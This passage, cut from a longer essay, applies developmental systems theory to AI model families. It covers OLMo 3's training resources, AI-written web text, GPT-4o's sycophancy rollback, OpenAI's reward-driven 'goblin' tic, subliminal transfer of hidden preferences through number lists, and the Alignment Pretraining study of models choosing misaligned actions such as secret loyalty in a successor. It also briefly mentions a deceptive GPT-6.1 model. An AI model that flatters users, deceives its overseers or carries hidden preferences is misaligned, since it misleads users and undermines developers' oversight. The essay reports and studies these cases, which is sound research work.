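| Checkpoints | Saved throughout training | Made by the process, then left to descendants | Continually during training |

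Most of the text comes from outside the family. Ai2 took its web pages from Common Crawl, which archives the public web, and collected the scientific papers with its own crawler. That crawler identifies itself, follows site owners' instructions for crawlers, and does not bypass paywalls. If an owner blocks it, the papers will still exist, but the next OLMo model will not learn from them unless Ai2 finds another copy. This is the closest parallel in OLMo 3 to a crab losing access to shells.

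OLMo 3 learned from a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and the site has changed every day since. Listing "Wikipedia" without a date would suggest a closer connection to the current site than the model had.

Training does not use up text as a crab uses up a shell, since any number of models can train on the same page. The team repeated some sources to get enough good text, turning 137 billion tokens of GitHub code into 409 billion, but avoided repeating any category more than about four to seven times. Returns diminish quickly after a handful of repetitions, so the supply of good text still limits what the developer can build.

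#### Text written by other models

The synthetic text is hard to classify because models from several families wrote it. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote examples of step-by-step reasoning. The label "synthetic" also covers some material that no language model wrote, including 5 billion tokens from a collection that fits existing test questions into templates.

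Qwen3 is a persistent resource for the OLMo lineage because it would exist even if Ai2 had never built a model. The pages that Qwen3 rewrote for Ai2 would not exist otherwise, so they belong with the things that the process makes for itself. The Bermuda crabs also used shells made by another lineage, but unlike Ai2, they could not have new ones made for them.

In at least one case, Ai2 switched to a different model to write training text. A published set of rewritten mathematics pages had improved a test model, but its licence carried restrictions because Meta's Llama models had written it. The team gave the same instructions to Qwen3 and made its own version. In small training tests, the original set raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 16.0 points and the new one by 18.5, though the new set was also larger. The method of making the text recurred even though a different model did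 the writing.

OLMo 2 is the clearest case of a parent model supplying training data for its successor. To teach OLMo 3 to handle long documents, the team inserted questions and tasks into scientific papers. OLMo 2 wrote all of them, including quizzes, debates and questions about how often a word appeared. The team had tried several other models, so using OLMo 2 was a choice they may not repeat for the next generation.

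Another resource moved to an earlier stage of training between generations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 post-trained OLMo 2 with its existing Tülu 3 recipe. In OLMo 3, 1.1 billion tokens of example answers from Tülu 3 went into midtraining, before the base model was finished. A list of ingredients would include Tülu 3 for both generations without showing this change.

Token counts are also a poor guide to influence. Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as the main run, but it raised the 32-billion-weight model's average score on the team's mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7. Some of that gain probably came from reducing the size of each adjustment to the weights, which often improves a model at the end of training. To control for this, the team's smaller tests compared new data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and several of the synthetic sets still gave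 much better results.

#### Rewards and checkpoints

The program that checks OLMo 3's answers in reinforcement learning is a stored file that Ai2 can reuse for years, but each reward score is new because it depends on an answer the model has just written. "Reward signals" therefore needs two entries, one for the rule and one for the scores. OLMo 3 was also trained on problems that no program could check, where the scores depend on some other judge.

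Checkpoints can change category. During OLMo 3's training, they were mostly resources that the process made for itself. For example, the team averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-document run to produce the final base model. But OLMo 2's checkpoints also helped in making OLMo 3, although the new model took no weights from them. The team used the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model to find which tests gave unreliable scores, and 25 small OLMo 2 models to find which tests were informative at a small scale. The results affected how the team judged data for OLMo 3. OLMo 3 therefore inherited measuring tools from OLMo 2 that would not appear in any count of weights or tokens.

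### What Anthropic reuses

Closed developers say much less about their data, but Anthropic has described three resources that can pass from one Claude model to the next.

One source is conversations with users. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their chats and coding sessions are used to train future models. The change did not apply to business customers or to developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if a user agrees, or 30 days if the user declines.

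Conversations depend on both users and a deployed model, so they are not persistent. They come closest to the collective kind, because many copies of several Claude models talk to people at once and no single model produces the whole supply. With a five-year limit, a conversation could also outlast the model that took part in it and be used to train several later ones. But the supply depends on permission. A user can change the setting, and Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations in future training.

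OLMo 3 has a weaker version of this resource, inherited from the deployment of a model in another family rather than one of its own ancestors. Its post-training examples include answers to about 76,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT.

Anthropic also reuses text written by earlier Claude models. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training material, including example conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. If Anthropic does train a later model on this text, the text is a resource left by a parent. It may also carry traits that a reader would not notice, as experiments on data passed between models have shown.

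The constitution is a written statement of the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It replaced a 2023 list of separate principles with a longer explanation of the reasons behind them. Anthropic renews it far less often than it releases models. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on the new text. According to the acknowledgements, Claude models also drafted some passages.

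The constitution probably belongs among the collective resources, since staff and several models contributed to it. People at Anthropic wrote most of it and decided what stayed in it, so calling it something one model left to another would exaggerate the models' part. Calling it persistent would also be wrong, because nobody would have written it if there had been no Claude. Anthropic has released the text for anyone to use, so another company could train a model on it. For that company's first model, the constitution would be a persistent resource, like a hole in a tree that a bird uses instead of building a nest.

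Griffiths and Gray similarly compared building a nest, maintaining one from an earlier generation, and living where suitable holes already exist. They saw a basic similarity among the three because the bird's use of the nest may have an evolutionary explanation in each case. The four kinds classify resources by origin, which does not determine how much a resource matters.

### Who writes the web

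Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people wrote most of the text on the web, with exceptions such as machine translation and automatic spam. The web would have been much the same if nobody had built the early GPT models, so language models drew on it roughly as a eucalyptus draws on sunlight, which earlier generations of trees did not produce.

It is no longer safe to assume that people wrote the text on the web. In October 2025 Graphite, a search-marketing company, published an analysis of 65,000 English-language articles sampled from Common Crawl and dated January 2020 to May 2025. It ran each article through a commercial detector and counted it as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to a model. The AI share of new articles reached about half in November 2024 and then stayed roughly level.

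One weakness of the method is that the detector also flagged 4.2% of the articles from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which people must have written. Another is that articles drafted by a person and polished by a model, or the reverse, do not fit well into two groups. In 2025 Ahrefs, another search-marketing company, looked instead for any AI-written text in 900,000 new pages. It found some in 74% of them but judged only 2.5% to be entirely AI-written. Both companies found a lot of machine text on the new web, but the share depended heavily on what they counted as AI-written.

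Neither figure estimates the AI-written share of OLMo 3's training data. Graphite measured new articles, while OLMo 3's web text came from 104 crawls that include many years of older pages. The AI-written share is therefore probably well below half, but two of the team's methods may have raised it. Where pages were nearly identical, the team kept the most recently crawled copy. It also scored pages with a quality filter trained partly on ChatGPT conversations as examples of good text, so the filter could favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers, whoever wrote them. Ettinger and colleagues do not report how much such text got through.

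Even a perfect detector would not settle the classification, because a collective resource is one that *the population* makes, and we have to decide which models belong to the population. If it includes every language model whose output reaches the web, AI-written pages resemble the litter under eucalypts. If it includes only the OLMo models, nearly all of those pages come from outside, since the OLMo models probably write a tiny part of the web. A new GPT model, by contrast, may learn from a good deal of text that its own ancestors wrote, because ChatGPT is widely used.

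Web text therefore needs at least two entries. Text from before November 2022 can stay among the persistent resources with little risk of error. Later text mixes human writing with model output, and its place depends on the model family. Like the Bermuda shells, the older text is a supply that nobody can add to. Developers who want text that is almost certainly human have to use it, and they may want such text because repeated training on model output can reduce variety.

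### Two mistakes in making the list

One mistake is to list every cause. The OLMo 3 team ran midtraining twice on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and the models averaged 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics tests. The seeds therefore helped to cause the scores, as did the faults in the computing cluster that set reinforcement learning back by at least a day. But the next generation will have different seeds and faults, so neither helps to explain what OLMo models have in common, and Griffiths and Gray's definition of a developmental resource excludes them.

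The definition still allows a very long list. Every OLMo model needs electricity, as every eucalyptus needs sunlight, and both count as persistent resources. In practice, it makes sense to record the items whose replacement would change the models in a way that could carry over to the next generation. A new filter for web pages might do this, but a new electricity supplier would not.

The opposite mistake is to list only what a developer stores as files. After releasing OLMo 3 Think, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, with more passes over the same training problems, and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think. The score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on one test of following instructions and fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on a test of general conversation. A list of datasets, code and base models would be the same for both models, but the later one had trained for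 longer, producing new answers and receiving new scores at every step.

A list of files also leaves out the order of the training steps, which differs between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 models learned to handle long documents before midtraining, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models did so after it, and Zhipu's GLM 4.5 did so only after training on example answers.

Know-how is harder to list. The OLMo 3 team tried four learning rates in parallel when it trained the 32-billion-weight model on example answers, because theory could not predict the best one for a given base model. The best rate is easy to save, but it may be wrong for the next base model, so the team is more likely to repeat the search than to reuse the rate.

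## Telling inherited traits from accidents of one model

The inventory of OLMo 3 left out random seeds because they don't help explain what OLMo models have in common. To apply that rule, we have to know which traits the models share and why. A developer who mistakes a one-off quirk for a family trait will look for its source in the wrong places, and one who makes the opposite mistake will be surprised when the quirk comes back in a later model.

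### Elvis Presley, thumbs and scars

Griffiths and Gray had to deal with this problem because of an objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. He argued that if a developmental system contains everything that affects how a person develops, then Elvis Presley is part of his own. The same would go for every teacher, illness and car accident in a person's life. Each person's system would be unique, and nothing would recur from one generation to the next for evolution to work on.

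Griffiths and Gray replied by separating evolved traits from individual traits. The thumb is an evolved trait because people have thumbs as a result of their ancestors having them, and the interactions that build a thumb have taken place in every generation since. A scar from a knife slip has no such history, so it is an individual trait. Griffiths and Gray include in the developmental system only the resources that help to produce evolved traits. The mother's blood supply therefore counts, but the knife does not, and neither does Elvis, even though his records affected Sterelny.

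Here, calling a trait "evolved" means only that its history in the lineage explains why the present generation has it. Natural selection may or may not have favoured the trait.

Nobody can tell whether a new habit in the latest model of a family is an evolved trait or an individual one by examining that model alone, however thoroughly. On this criterion, every evolved trait starts as an individual trait in its first bearer. The first aphid to carry *Buchnera* had an individual trait, which became an evolved one only as her descendants repeated it.

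### The lyrebird's song and Lorenz's goose

The scar raises a second difficulty. The wound happened once, but the skin's ability to close wounds with scar tissue evolved, as the thumb did. The same mark is therefore an individual trait if we describe it as a scar below the left thumb and an evolved trait if we describe it as healed skin.

Griffiths and Gray therefore ask under what description a trait recurs. Lyrebirds imitate the sounds around them, mostly other birds but occasionally a camera or a chainsaw. Their evolutionary history explains why a male mimics what he hears, but not why he mimics one particular camera. The same is true of imprinting. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz hand-reared a goose called Martina, who followed him as she would have followed her mother. Her attachment recurs across generations of geese if it is described as attachment to whatever looks after a gosling first,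 but not if it is described as attachment to Lorenz.

Particular content can sometimes be inherited, as well as the general capacity. In the 1930s and 1940s people moved some lyrebirds to Tasmania, where there are no whipbirds, and the population reportedly went on giving whipbird calls for decades. Young birds must have learned the call from older lyrebirds, so in Tasmania imitating whipbirds was itself a recurring trait. Only a comparison across generations could have revealed this.

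### Sorting the traits of a model

To apply the same reasoning to models, a researcher describes the trait in several ways, from narrow to broad, and chooses a measure for each that works unchanged on different models, such as a word count for a verbal habit. The researcher then applies these measures to the model's parent, siblings and successors. Copies of the same weights add no evidence that the trait is inherited. A release that continues training from the same weights adds a little, since a trait can survive there simply because nothing removed it. A successor with a new base model adds the most, because training had to produce the trait again.

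If the trait does recur, the next step is to find the resource that brings it back. The forester with the cuttings used the right method, which is to change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see whether the trait changes. Developers can do this more easily than most biologists because they can rerun a stage of training with one ingredient missing. They seldom publish such tests on their commercial models, so the evidence on the two best-documented incidents comes mainly from a company's own investigation.

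### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the new version as endorsing harmful statements, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it uncritically praised almost any idea a user had, including delusions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy. By 29 April OpenAI had restored an earlier version.

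OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It published a longer account on 2 May. In a passage highlighted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, OpenAI wrote that it had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement in early tests, but the company thought that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy. It had added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to training as an extra reward signal, and it believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

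Described narrowly, the flattery of that week looks like an accident of one model. It appeared in one version, which OpenAI withdrew within days, and neither explanation mentions a later model built from that version's weights.

If the trait is described more broadly, as a tendency to please, the remark about the main reward signal supports a different answer. A signal can hold sycophancy in check only if something is already pushing towards it, so the tendency must have existed before the April update. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Any model that learns from people's approval, including a successor, is under the same pressure. How much flattery results depends on the balance of rewards in each version.

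The rollback was a rough experiment, because the same users went back to older weights and, by OpenAI's account, to more balanced answers. That ties the flattery to the update as a whole but doesn't show which change was responsible, and OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part". Separating their effects would mean retraining the update several times, leaving out one change each time.

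Restoring old weights also leaves other resources in place. If OpenAI kept the ratings people gave to flattering answers that week, a later model could learn from them. OpenAI also planned to give more importance to long-term satisfaction, to steer training and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) away from sycophancy, and to test for more problems of this kind. If it followed through, the main thing later models inherited from the April update was a set of precautions against sycophancy.

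### The goblins

The second incident is sillier and more informative. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were rare, and nobody was very alarmed.

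GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions some months later, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had used to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

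That would explain goblins only in Nerdy answers. But when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI describes a loop that can then amplify the habit. The model produces more answers with the tic, some of those become examples for further training, and the model learns from them to use the tic more often. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins. A wider search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

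OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used goblin and similar words more than GPT-5.4 did, even compared with GPT-5.4's answers outside Nerdy. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. For Codex, it resorted to an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the published prompt included the instruction twice.

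In November 2025 the goblins could have passed for an accident of GPT-5.1. By the following April they had appeared in at least three releases. Which description one uses still matters a great deal:

- The Nerdy personality did not recur in GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had stopped offering it.
- The word "goblin" did recur, in GPT-5.4 and again in GPT-5.5.
- A taste for odd creatures in metaphors recurred too, and is probably the best description, since a filter for the word "goblin" alone would have let the raccoons and pigeons through.

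The resource that carried the habit is harder to identify. OpenAI's account puts every step of the loop in post-training, so the habit could have lasted from release to release without any new pretraining. GPT-5.5 might have picked it up from example answers, from the faulty reward if OpenAI was still using it, or from weights it shared with earlier models. OpenAI has not said which of these models share a base. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a successor without the habit would confirm that at least one of the two changes mattered, but not which. Separating their effects would take four versions of one model, with and without the reward and with and without the filter.

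A reward can only favour a word that the model already uses sometimes, so the model's first uses of "goblin" also need an explanation. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly across ChatGPT instead of concentrating it in Nerdy. This is a good reason to attribute the growth to the reward, but the first few uses could still have come from the web.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

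Anyone can search training data for the word "goblin", but Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through data that contains no sign of it.

In the basic design, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest without showing it the prompt about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often says cats.

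The effect appeared reliably when Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, though only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, so the numbers do not carry a message that any model could decode. A likely explanation is that learning to reproduce a teacher's numbers pushes the student's weights towards the teacher's, and that this transfers other traits only when the two started with the same weights.

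Within a model family, text written by one release could pass hidden preferences to the next if the two share a base model or if the later one continues from the earlier one's weights. A successor that starts from new random weights would not meet this condition. OLMo 3 learned from questions that OLMo 2 wrote and may have picked up some visible habits from them, but its separate pretraining makes hidden transfer unlikely.

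Later work has narrowed the finding. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models. LoRA is a cheap way to adjust a model that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a table of the model's original weights, B and A are two much narrower tables that training fills in, and α scales the addition. The rank r determines how much the addition can express. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models.

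Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number lists, usually repeated the whole procedure with six separately generated datasets, and asked 50 differently worded questions 100 times each. Preferences transferred best at an intermediate LoRA rank. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, but the preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. A different random draw of number lists changed the result more than a different random seed in training.

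The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. These are results for wolves, using the best rank in each case. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers naming wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | None | 13.1% |
| Qwen's default | ChatGPT's | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's | 97.9% |
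| ChatGPT's | Qwen's default | 1.0% |

The training probably contributed little to the 19.9%, because students trained with no system prompt reached 19.1% when tested with ChatGPT's system prompt. It is therefore more accurate to say that these students learned to prefer wolves after a prompt that names Qwen than that they learned to prefer wolves in general. Nief and colleagues could remove most of the effect by switching off the LoRA addition at the word "Qwen" alone.

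Their title slightly overstates their evidence. They tested open models with a few billion weights and found the effect in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they could not examine the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably. For now, hidden transfer is a real possibility between closely related models, but it is a poor first guess when a trait appears across a whole family, because ordinary copying of visible habits, as with the goblins, needs fewer special conditions.

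### Traits that come from reading about AI

A trait can also come from text that no earlier model in the family wrote. The web contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn to behave like the AI they read about.

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four main versions differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on the ordinary mix. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text, and filled the gap by repeating other documents. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary mix plus about 1% machine-written documents. For one version,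 these documents described AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and for the other, they described AI systems behaving well.

Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned. A misaligned action was one that went against what the AI's developers or users intended. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor follow the official specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. The researchers had written the extra documents around 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles about AI safety. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

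| Reading about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over.

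Some of the difference survived post-training. All four models were trained on the same example answers and the same pairs of better and worse answers, with methods close to those of OLMo 3. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read the ordinary mix still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one with the good examples. However, the model that had read about AI behaving badly gave fewer misaligned answers after post-training than the one with the ordinary mix. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct a behaviour that the model has already learned to represent. A trait that pretraining produces can shrink or even reverse in a later stage, so measurements of a base model can't replace measurements of the released one.

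Adding the good examples late also worked. A base model trained on the ordinary mix received a further billion tokens of training, half of them good examples and half repeated from midtraining. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on good examples throughout. A developer could therefore add the trait to an existing base model, or fail to add it to the next one, through a small decision near the end of pretraining.

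The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about commercial models. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so their margins of error cover differences in question wording but not between training runs. I would not put much weight on the gap between 45% and 51%, though the fall to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance. Choosing between two printed options is also very different from acting. Their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, the source of the goblins.

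### When successors share a trait for some other reason

Tice and colleagues studied a single generation, so they could not observe a trait recurring. But their result shows how a trait could recur without passing from model to model. If two companies that share nothing each pretrain a model on the ordinary web, the two models may pick up the same expectations about how an AI behaves. The same could happen to two successive models from one company, and an observer might then think the second model inherited these expectations from the first, when each had learned them separately.

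A gardener can mistake the effect of poor soil for an inherited trait. A seedling grows beside its parent, and both have yellow leaves because the soil lacks iron. Moving the seedling to better soil would turn its new leaves green.

A developer's intentions can also make a trait look inherited. Farmers in many countries dock lambs' tails, so a flock can have short tails for a century. But the lambs are born with long tails and would keep them if the farmer stopped docking. Likewise, if OpenAI wants every GPT model to be polite, each model may be polite only because the company trained for it again.

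Griffiths and Gray count persistent resources as inherited, so they would not dismiss a trait merely because it depends on the web. Their test is whether this family's repeated relationship with the web explains the trait. A trait that every developer's models have may well recur, but it belongs to a much larger group than the family. A separate question is whether the engineers belong inside the cycle. If they do, their repeated wishes are one of the ways a trait recurs.

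The most informative comparison would start with two versions of a parent model that differ in one arbitrary habit. For instance, a developer could train one version to call a stubborn software bug a "goblin" and the other to call it a "knot", choosing at random which version gets which word. The same team would then build a successor from each version, using the same training recipe, web text and written goals, with each parent contributing whatever a parent model normally does.

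| Change | Hold fixed | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's habit | Web text, team, goals | Each successor has its own parent's habit |
| The parent's text, replaced with text from an unrelated model | Everything else, including any shared weights | The habit disappears, so the text was carrying it |
| The goals that the team trains for | Parent, web text | The trait follows the goals |
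| The web text, filtered as Tice and colleagues did | Parent, team, goals | The trait follows the text |

Cloud and colleagues' experiment is a small version of the first row, since the researchers chose the teacher's preference and the student had no other reason to share it. The first row doesn't cover traits that both parents share, so the other rows are needed.

An easier check is to look for the trait in models from other developers. If they have it too, it more likely came from the web or a common training method. This check is less reliable than it used to be, because other developers' models may have learned from the first family's output, either on the web or by distillation. Goblins in a rival's model, for example, might have come from ChatGPT's output. Training the comparison model only on text from before November 2022 would remove most of that risk, but it would also make the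 model differ from the family in other ways.

Traits that nobody wanted are useful here because the developer's goals can't explain why they recur. OpenAI did not ask for the goblins that kept returning, for example. But it did ask for playfulness, and if the trait is described that broadly, the company's goals are enough to explain its return.

The computing required limits how much of this testing anyone will do. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models, which are small by commercial standards, took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Testing how the web contributes to a large model's character would mean pretraining the model more than once. Tracing a habit that arises in post-training takes much less computing, because a developer can run every version of the test from one stored base model.

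## Testing whether training cycles evolve by selection

Suppose a gardener takes one cutting from a tree each year and fells the old tree once the cutting has rooted. Each cycle in this lineage starts the next, and the leaves keep their shape, so by Griffiths and Gray's criterion the shape is an inherited trait. But the lineage has no competitors and never leaves more than one descendant, so natural selection cannot act on it. The same would be true of a model family if one team built one model a year using the previous model's methods, even if every model were better than the one before.

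### Three conditions

Training cycles can evolve by selection only if they differ from one another, later cycles tend to inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many further cycles each cycle starts.

Variation and inheritance are fairly easy to find. Developers use different data mixes, rewards and training orders, and OLMo 3 took many of its methods from OLMo 2. Differences in the number of successors are harder to find. If every company replaces each of its models with exactly one new model, every training cycle leads to one more, and no recipe can leave more successors than another.

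Gilestro ran a small population of this kind, with three lineages that started from the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage trained on 300 examples of a new skill, such as answering science questions, and 150 examples of skills it had learned earlier, then passed the result to its successor. When the lineages never combined their weights, accuracy across the six skills rose from about 0.60 to 0.80. Each lineage left a single successor per generation, so this improvement was inherited without any selection between lineages.

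Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst lineage after each generation with a copy of the best. Accuracy rose sooner but finished at nearly the same level, 0.804 against 0.796 without selection. Selection made little difference by the end because training had taught every lineage the same skills. A single model taught all six skills also reached 0.80.

Differences in the number of successors can also be accidental. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor may have more children, but not because of any difference between them. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats this as a matter of degree, asking how much differences in reproduction depend on the intrinsic features of the things reproducing. Similarly, if a company ends a model family because it lost its funding for reasons unrelated to the models, the family did not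 end by selection.

### Fitness as the power to start more cycles

For Griffiths and Gray, one variant is fitter than another if its whole life cycle, interactions included, has more power to replicate itself. They could not define fitness as a match between an organism and its surroundings, as people often do, because their life cycle includes many of those surroundings. For example, eucalypts that shed more bark are fitter if their whole cycle of litter, fire and seedlings produces more such cycles than the rival one does.

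On this view, the fitness of a training cycle depends on its successors and not directly on its test scores. A mediocre model whose recipe ten laboratories copied could be fitter than a model that led every benchmark but whose data, methods and weights nobody used again. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* measures fitness by benchmark performance, on the stated assumption that developers are more likely to copy, keep and build on the models that perform best. That assumption could fail if the best model were too expensive to repeat.

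OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be selection between training cycles if OpenAI had run two variants of the cycle, one producing a more deceptive model than the other, and continued only the variant with the more honest model. A failed safety test alone does not make the decision selection, because OpenAI could repair the model and build the next one from it. The GPT-6.1 cycle would then have a successor, and the repair would be a change to a trait passed down the lineage.

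Counting immediate successors can also mislead. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes populations of very small models. Each model inherits a string of text that is both a program for training it and the text it learns to reproduce. The model's copy of the string, which sometimes contains errors, starts the next cycle.

In one experiment, Hintze chose the parents of each generation by how little computation their training used. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18. The mutant was the fittest member the population had ever had, if fitness is measured by immediate offspring. Hintze therefore counts only offspring that can themselves reproduce. The same caution applies to a release that inspires dozens of derivative models, none of which leads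 to further models.

### Selection at work in small models

Hintze's later population met all three conditions. To check inheritance, he followed a harmless error that had turned "ever" into "evs." in a part of the string that the program ignores. All 20 offspring of the mutant carried the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of these offspring.

He then gave each of 100 models the same computing budget. A model used some of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, so models that needed less computation to train could produce more offspring, and models that copied themselves more accurately had more offspring that worked. The first ancestor copied itself exactly about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations, the surviving models did so 92% of the time.

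Two mutations explain most of the rise. One, in generation 2, made the model slightly larger, and the other, in generation 3, made it learn faster. The ancestor made 2 exact copies out of 24, the model where the first mutation arose made 12 out of 21, and the model where the second arose made 21 out of 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations. This is one population, and only 7 to 12 of its members worked in generations 1 to 3, so chance probably affected which mutations were available to spread. But the mutations improved copying directly, which is good evidence that selection spread them.

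The experiments also show that traits can deteriorate when nobody tests them. One lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, such as the capital of France, but its success depended only on copying itself accurately and efficiently. After 300 steps, errors had changed 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100. Another lineage's success depended on its score in a simple game that involved catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps, while parts of its copying machinery got worse.

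These cycles resemble AI training cycles more closely than most digital evolution does, because every generation trains a new model from scratch. They differ from commercial training because the training text is the inherited string, so there is no web data, user base or team changing the recipe between generations.

*Task Ecologies* reports a similar experiment in which the inherited trait was part of the training recipe, the share of Lisp training code that kept its brackets. Models were fitter if they predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with its brackets shuffled. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The paper officially treats the trained model as the organism, but the trait that spread was a feature of how the model is trained, which is closer to Griffiths and Gray's view.

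The paper's theory assumes that the standard of success stays roughly fixed and does not depend on which other models are around. In the AI industry, new benchmarks, new demands from users and changes in engineers' goals can all break that assumption. The paper concludes that its conditions are more plausible in small laboratory populations than in commercial markets.

### Godfrey-Smith's three marks

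Even when variation, inheritance and unequal success are present, it may be unclear what is reproducing. A herd of buffalo can split into two herds, but this is a much looser kind of reproduction than a buffalo having a calf. Godfrey-Smith proposed three criteria for judging such cases, each a matter of degree. He designed them for things whose parts can also reproduce on their own, as an animal's cells can.

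One mark is the bottleneck, the narrowing between generations that Dawkins also stressed. Another is a division between reproductive parts and the rest, as between an animal's egg cells and its skin. The third is integration, which is how much the parts depend on each other and work as a whole.

The entries for the two AI cases in this table are rough judgements, since Godfrey-Smith did not write about them.

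| Case | Bottleneck | Reproductive and other parts | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | One cell | Sharply divided | High |
| A buffalo herd | None, since a whole group leaves | Hardly divided | Low |
| OLMo 2 to OLMo 3 | Weights start afresh, but software and methods pass on in bulk | Partly divided, since the next base model takes no weights from the released one | Moderate, since Ai2 fits the stages to each other but gets much of the material elsewhere |
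| Composer's live updates | None, since all the weights pass on | Not divided, since the model in use is also the parent | High within the loop, which needs fresh responses to the current model |

OLMo 3 had the fresh start that Griffiths and Gray require, but it had no bottleneck because it inherited so much other than weights. Composer's updates have neither a fresh start nor a bottleneck.

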